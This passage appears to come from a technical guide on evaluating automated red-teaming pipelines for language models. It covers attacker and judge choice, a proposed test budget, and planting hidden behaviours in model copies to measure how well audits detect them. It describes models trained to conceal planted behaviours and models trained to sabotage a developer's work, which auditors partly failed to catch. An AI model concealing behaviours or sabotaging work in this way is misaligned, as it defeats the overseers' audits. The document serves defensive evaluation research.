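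Using a separate session for the attacker is an easy first step. If the attacker still refuses, the tester needs a model without refusal training. For example, Wallace and colleagues used an internal model trained only to be helpful when they compared ways of allocating an attacker's budget.

### Attackers and judges from the target's family

It is harder to show that an attacker has missed failures because it shares the target's blind spots. Kurakin and colleagues also ran attackers from other developers against Argon. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded in about 3% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in no more than 1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash may share blind spots with Argon because they belong to the same family, or Kimi and GLM may be slightly better attackers. The results can't separate these explanations because the only other target in the comparison was also a Gemini model. The differences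 could also be noise, since the paper reports both 83% and 89% for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash. Argon did best against itself, so using a weaker attacker led to more missed failures here than any blind spot shared within the family.

The evidence on judges is mixed. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) took 178 attempts in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was attacker, target and judge, and had GPT-5.4 judge them again. The two judges agreed on 92.1%. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 judged harmful an attempt that Haiku had marked as a failed attack. Dingeto and Leeney find this reassuring because it means Haiku had not inflated the attack success rate. But missed failures are the more worrying error for someone relying on a clean result. The disagreements alone don't show which judge was right.

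*VirtualCrime* (2026) compared 32 pairs of judge and attacker and found no sign that judges favoured models from their own provider, although only five of the pairs shared a provider. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model check the verdicts of a Qwen judge. On three of four kinds of bias, a checker from another model family worked better than a second Qwen model. On the fourth, sycophancy, checking with GPT-4o gave slightly worse results than no check.

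So a judge from another model family is worth adding, but it isn't automatically better. It can score stored replies without running the target again, and people can then focus on the replies where the judges disagree.

### Planting flaws to measure what a pipeline finds

Swapping attackers and judges can show that a pipeline missed something, but not how much it usually misses. To estimate that, a developer can train known flaws into copies of the target and have people who don't know the flaws run the pipeline on them. If it finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, it catches an estimated 70% of flaws, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. If the pipeline also found seven natural flaws in the real target, the estimated total would be 7 / 0.7 = 10, so about three would remain unfound. The test should include unmodified copies too, because a pipeline that flags every model would appear to catch every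 flaw.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

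The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write such texts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of runs it never used the tool.

How the researchers planted a flaw affected the result even more. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. A developer who plants flaws in only one way could therefore badly misjudge how much the pipeline finds.

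Different methods also found different flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that holds many test conversations with a model. The agent's overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It identified a behaviour involving animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. A pipeline that uses both methods is more likely to find both behaviours.

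Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives similar figures. One agent found a hidden goal in only 13% of runs and tended to get stuck on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams found a hidden goal in the original version of this exercise. Another Anthropic agent, built for broad testing, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to go through the many transcripts it produced.

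A pipeline can even find a flaw and still report a clean result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all three within two hours and did not flag either harmless model. Petri had scored nearly every conversation correctly, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them, partly because even the harmless models often misbehaved in unrelated ways.

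Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal representations, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerges gradually during ordinary training. People also plant flaws they have thought of, and a pipeline built by the same people is likely to look for them. The saboteurs in Anthropic's test had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and they sabotaged some work unrelated to the company, which gave the auditor more chances to notice.

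However, some planted flaws could be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to admit their behaviour, while a natural flaw may appear openly once someone asks the right question. The pipeline could therefore find a larger share of natural flaws than of planted ones, but it is safer to assume that it will do worse on natural flaws.

All these studies planted hidden behaviours, so their figures don't apply directly to jailbreaks or prompt injections. To test a pipeline on those, a developer could train copies of the target to be vulnerable to particular uncommon strategies and see whether the pipeline finds them.

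### A procedure for a mixed pipeline

A tester can combine these checks with the search methods in one procedure.

1. Make a cheap broad pass, with a few independent attempts at every goal by a capable language model. Existing tools can help. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, for example, supplies more than 170 starting scenarios and lets the tester choose the auditor, target and judge separately.
2. Build an archive with goal and strategy as its descriptors.
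3. Run a different kind of search on some of the goals that remain. After two steps with a language model, this could be a token search if the tester has the weights or useful probabilities, or otherwise a trained attacker from another family.
4. Run the first three steps on copies of the target with planted flaws, with the same number of attempts per goal.
5. Have people read replies and attack some of the hardest goals themselves.
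6. Rerun every successful attack to check that it works more than once.

Here is one way to divide 25,000 runs of the target among 100 goals, assuming the worst case for the budget, in which no goal is achieved early.

| Step | Goals or attacks | Runs for each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pass | 100 goals | 20 | 2,000 |
| Archive | 100 goals | 60 | 6,000 |
| Different search | 20 goals | 300 | 6,000 |
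| Planted flaws, all three searches | 20 flaws | 380 | 7,600 |
| Human attackers | 10 goals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reruns | Up to 120 attacks | 20 | 2,400 |

The planted flaws take the largest share because each needs as much effort as a real goal that goes through all three searches. With fewer runs on each planted flaw, the pipeline would look worse at finding flaws than it is. The tester should draw the 20 goals for the third search at random, unless some failures would be much more harmful than others. A random draw gives some idea of what the same search would find on the other 80.

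Suppose the three searches find no failures in the real target. On the copies, the first two searches find eight of the 20 planted flaws, and the third brings the total to 14. If real weaknesses are as easy to find as the planted flaws, the pipeline would miss 60% of them for the 80 goals that had only two searches and 30% for the 20 that had all three.

Now suppose five of the 100 goals are in fact vulnerable, one among the 20 and four among the 80. The chance of a clean result would be

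0.3 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 4%

Five vulnerable goals are therefore unlikely, but the searches would miss a single vulnerable goal among the 80 in 60% of cases. If natural weaknesses are only half as easy to find as planted ones, the chance of missing all five rises to 0.65 × 0.8⁴, or about 27%. Running the third search on the other 80 goals would reduce this to about 12%, but the extra 24,000 runs would nearly double the budget.

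The report on such a test should give the runs per goal at each step and the attacker's access to the target. It should name the attacker models and describe their instructions and any memory they kept, since the same model can do far better with a library of strategies. It should name the judge and give the number of refusals, the number of errors, and the number of verdicts that people checked. In this example, the main finding would be that three searches made 14,000 attempts on 100 goals without a success but found 14 of 20 planted flaws. The report should add that only 20 of the 100 goals went through all three searches.
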